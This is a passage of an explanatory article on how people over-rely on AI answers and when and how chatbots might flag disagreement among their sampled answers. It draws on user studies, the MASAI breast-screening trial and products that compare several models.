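In the main experiment, however, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Some of that difference may come from more careful people choosing to click. Most people who clicked still gave the wrong answer, although the sources were generally accurate and relevant.

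People also neglect checks that need no expertise. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos with help from an AI assistant. In the last round, the researchers secretly replaced the assistant with one that gave some participants wrong answers. Those who had not watched the relevant part of the video got about 20% of the questions right. They saw no conflicting answer that might have prompted them to check.

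Three of the ten people in the *RELIC* study asked for evidence from outside the model, and one explained that they had seen models make errors confidently. But one of the students who saw ten GPT-4 answers about the density of Jupiter and Saturn said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google."

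## When and how should a disagreement be shown?

A disagreement flag interrupts everyone who sees it, including users whose answer was right. A developer can decide whether to show it by comparing its expected benefit with its cost. The flag is worthwhile if:

chance of an error given disagreement × harm avoided by acting on the flag > cost of the interruption

The chance of an error is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. The harm avoided depends on what users can do, so it is zero if nothing they can do would help. The drawbacks of showing a disagreement include the time spent checking, any right answers that users reject, and the time of other people, such as pharmacists.

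Suppose a chatbot's samples disagree equally often on drug doses and on films' release years, and that one flag in eight marks a wrong answer, as in the earlier example of a model with 50 errors per 1,000 answers. The table measures harm in the minutes a person would give up to avoid it. The amounts are invented, and the figure for doses is an average, because most wrong doses do little damage but a few are dangerous.

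| | Drug dose | Film's release year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a flagged answer is wrong | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Harm avoided if it is wrong | 1,000 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Expected benefit of the flag | 125 minutes | 15 seconds |
| Cost of checking | 10 minutes (a five-minute call for two people) | 1 minute |
| Lowest chance of error that justifies a flag | 1% | 50% |

The dose flag is clearly worthwhile and the film flag isn't, even though the samples disagree equally often. A single threshold for all topics would therefore show too many flags about films or too few about doses. The stakes also depend on the user's purpose, which the chatbot may not know. A lawyer checking whether a film is still under copyright has much more to lose from a wrong release year than someone settling an argument.

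### Choosing what to read twice

Asking the AI every question more than once takes time and computing power, even when no flag appears. Breast screening has the same problem, because two radiologists read every mammogram even though nearly all the women are healthy. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial system scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists first read the images without the marks. In both groups, radiologists could refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting.

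The first five rows of results come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the last comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
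|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening in the AI group needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than in the other group. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but Gommers and colleagues ruled out an increase of more than 20%, the limit set in advance. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both.

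Selection worked because the AI's scores concentrated the cancers in a small group. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported on the first 80,000 women. The 7% of mammograms in the AI group that scored 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found, or one cancer per 14 mammograms. Among mammograms that scored 1 to 7, radiologists found one cancer per 5,000 or so. At 50 mammograms an hour, the readings avoided would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months.

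The trial can't show how much of the extra detection came from selective double reading, because radiologists in the AI group also saw the AI's scores and marks. The results therefore support dropping most second readings only when a good AI assists the remaining reader. The trial was also limited to a single Swedish programme with mostly experienced readers.

Some researchers propose having AI read scans first and pass only the high-risk ones to radiologists. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations in which this approach could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Under double reading, a cut of more than half requires leaving some scans without a human reader.

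#### Which AI questions to repeat

A chatbot could likewise give each question a risk score and generate extra answers only for the riskiest ones. If it generated four extra answers for 7% of questions, the share of mammograms read twice in MASAI, it would produce 280 extra answers per 1,000 questions, compared with 4,000 if it did this for every question.

A good score would be hard to build. According to Lång and colleagues, the developers of the MASAI system used more than 200,000 examinations, with over 10,000 marked, biopsy-confirmed cancers. A chatbot developer would need a similarly large set of questions with confirmed answers, covering far more subjects, and would have to retest the score with each new model. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute because it can be high on errors the model always repeats.

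Potential harm is easier to judge in advance than the chance of an error. Software can identify a question about doses or combining medicines without assessing whether the answer is right. A reasonable starting point would be to have the AI answer a question more than once when a mistake could do serious harm and the user has some way to check the answer.

For the selected questions, one answer from a different model would probably be a better use of computing than several more from the first. Ten answers from Gemini 3 Pro took nine minutes. Running samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computing.

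The comparison with MASAI is limited because a radiologist read even the mammograms with the lowest scores, whereas a chatbot answer that the system doesn't repeat has had no check.

### Ways to display a conflict

The most complete display puts the full answers side by side. A user may notice that one answer mentions an ingredient the other missed. But the user has to find the difference, which people in the earlier studies found tiring or difficult. This display works better for open-ended advice, where several answers may be acceptable, than for a question about a dose.

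#### Marking the doubtful claim

Software can instead mark the one claim in an answer that needs checking. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tested this by asking people which car in a pair had more cargo space for its length. In one task, the AI search tool tended to give a wrong figure.

In a first experiment with 90 participants and no highlighting, 47% of those using the AI tool completed the misleading task correctly, compared with 93% of those using an ordinary search engine. Nobody who got a wrong answer from the AI tried to refine the question.

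The second experiment gave 120 people an AI search tool with one of three displays. One had no highlighting, and another marked a number in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. The third also marked the other numbers in green. On the misleading task, accuracy was 26% with no highlighting, 53% with red only, and 58% with red and green. Accuracy was high on the easier tasks with all three displays.

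Highlighting also led people to check more selectively. Among those who saw it and began with a direct comparison of the two cars, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question when the first answer was right, compared with 15 of 31 on the misleading task.

The follow-ups worked partly because Spatharioti and colleagues supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the misleading task, so asking again usually produced the right figure. An ordinary chatbot might repeat the error. The experiment is therefore good evidence that marking a specific claim gets people to look again, but weaker evidence that looking again will help them. The highlighting was also based on the model's probabilities rather than on disagreement between samples.

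#### Showing a count

A count such as "6 of 10" briefly shows how divided the samples are, but it is easy to misread as a 60% chance of being right. A model that always repeats the same error would score 10 of 10. People tend to follow a majority, so a count may push them towards the most common answer when they ought to check. A count is more useful to someone who knows what it measures, such as a developer testing a model.

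#### Hedging in words

A chatbot can express doubt in the answer itself. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 American adults answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Some had no AI. The others saw answers, half of them wrong, based on those of a real AI search tool. One of these groups saw no hedges. Two groups saw hedges on a random half of the answers, one in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") and the other in general terms ("It's not clear, but...").

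Participants got 63.9% of the questions right with unhedged AI answers, 72.8% with first-person hedges and 67.9% with general ones. Only the first-person improvement was statistically significant. People without the AI scored 74.2%, so the hedges made a poor AI less harmful but still not useful. The next table separates the questions by whether the AI was right.

| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
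|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| General group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| General group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

The hedges were random, so they gave no information about which answers were wrong. They helped because half of the answers were wrong and people could look elsewhere. In the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. On these rough figures, random hedging would lower overall accuracy if the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. With a more accurate model, hedges have to appear mainly on the wrong answers to help.

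In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. General hedges added about 23 seconds per question. Participants disagreed about what a hedge meant. Of the 186 who saw hedges, 102 thought the AI had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to appear more human. A disagreement flag can avoid this confusion by giving the reason for the doubt.

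The choice of words can have a much larger effect. In a test reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". Even similar phrases had different effects. People relied on the answer 52% of the time when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 68% of the time when it began "I'm fairly sure it's". If users rely on a hedged answer only 4% of the time, they will also reject it nearly every time it is right.

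#### Adding a next step

A flag can also include advice on what to do. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that sorts AI readings of mammograms into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases. For uncertain cases, it advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment. Radiologists found 95% of cancers with this guidance (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. The rate of false alarms did not differ significantly.

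These are early conference results, and the researchers want larger studies. About a third of the women whom unassisted radiologists cleared had cancer, so the test set must also have contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does. A lay user can't rely on their own assessment of a dose, so their next step has to be checking a leaflet, asking a pharmacist or waiting if that is safe.

### Ignored flags

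People who see many false alarms may start to dismiss alarms without checking, which is known as alarm fatigue. An unnecessary flag about a film wastes the minute spent checking it, and it could also make the user ignore a later flag about a dose.

To avoid disturbing radiologists with too many marks, the MASAI trial allowed marks on only about 30% of mammograms. Lång and colleagues cite research showing that older software for marking mammograms had raised false alarms and costs so much that screening programmes could not justify it.

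Even rare and well-targeted flags often led to no action. The AI labelled 1.2% of mammograms as extra high risk, and the trial told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them. Among the first 80,000 women, 136 of the 189 recalled from this group had cancer. The radiologists examined the images and may usually have had good reasons to dismiss a flag, so the low recall rate is not evidence of fatigue. But it shows that developers can't assume users will act on every flag, even when the instructions tell them to.

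The experiments with chatbots and AI search were too short to measure fatigue. Participants answered eight questions in the hedging study and completed three tasks in the highlighting study. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again, which is an early warning. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none.

### Wording for a dose question

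Suppose someone took two Tylenol tablets at 8 a.m. and asks whether they can take two more at noon. The answer depends partly on the product, since the usual wait is at least four hours for regular tablets and eight for an extended-release version. Ideally, the chatbot would ask which product they took. If it answers without asking, a developer could show notices like these, which would need testing with users.

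| Situation | Notice |
|---|---|
| The model's samples split | "Don't take more yet. This AI gave conflicting answers to your question: sometimes yes, sometimes wait until 4 p.m. Check the packet for the time between doses and the daily limit, or ask a pharmacist." |
| The model's samples agree | "Nobody has checked this answer. Before you take more, check the packet for the time between doses and the daily limit." |
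| A different model dissents | "Don't take more yet. Two AIs disagree: one answered yes, the other answered wait until 4 p.m. Either could be wrong. Check the packet for the time between doses and the daily limit, or ask a pharmacist." |

The two conflict notices begin with the safest action and then show exactly where the answers disagree. "Don't take more yet" would be the wrong opening for a medicine that is dangerous to delay.

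The first notice leaves out the count so that users don't take the majority answer as settled. It also attributes the conflict to the AI. In the hedging study, people were more likely to blame the AI's limitations when the hedge was in the first person, and more likely to blame a hard question or conflicting information when the hedge was general. When a model contradicts itself on the same question, the user should know that the inconsistency came from the model.

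The third notice omits how many samples the first model gave. If the first model answered "yes" ten times and a second model answered "wait" once, a score of ten to one would be misleading, because the ten answers may all repeat one mistake.

#### Why agreement is not a check

When the samples agree, the notice doesn't mention the agreement. "No conflict found" is true, but a user could easily take it to mean that someone had compared the answer with a reliable source, which repeating a question doesn't do.

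A green tick would have the same problem. In the car experiment, adding green to the red highlighting raised accuracy only from 53% to 58%, a small difference for groups of about 40 people. If green meant that all samples agreed, it would also appear whenever they all gave the same wrong answer. The experiments with panels of AIs suggest that agreement can persuade people to abandon a right answer, so a green tick on a wrong one could do harm.

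When repeated answers to a low-stakes question agree, it is probably best to show no notice. For questions about doses, the advice to check the packet should appear whether or not the answers agree.

### Products that compare models

Some companies already show users where different models disagree. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched Model Council in February 2026. It sends one question to three models, and another model reviews the results (Design Compass, *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs*, 2026). According to the product's help text, the combined answer shows where the models agree and differ (Castellano, *What is Model Council?*). The feature comes with a subscription that costs $200 a month.

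The help text's advice to "dig deeper" where models disagree is sensible. Its advice to "Move forward with confidence" where they agree goes too far for a medical question, because models from different companies make some of the same errors. Perplexity's approach also depends on the reviewing model detecting and reporting every important conflict.

Microsoft offers customers in its early-access programme a feature of the same name in Researcher, a research tool within Copilot. It runs a GPT model from OpenAI and a Claude model from Anthropic on the same question, keeps both full reports, and adds a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what each contributes. Users can check the full reports for conflicts that the summary missed, although reading two long reports takes more work.

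*The Star Chamber*, a tool for reviewing code, similarly shows programmers where several models agree and disagree. Programmers can often settle a disagreement by running the code, an option that someone asking about a medicine doesn't have.

Neither Perplexity's help text nor Microsoft's description includes any results on whether users make better decisions, notice more errors or check more sources.
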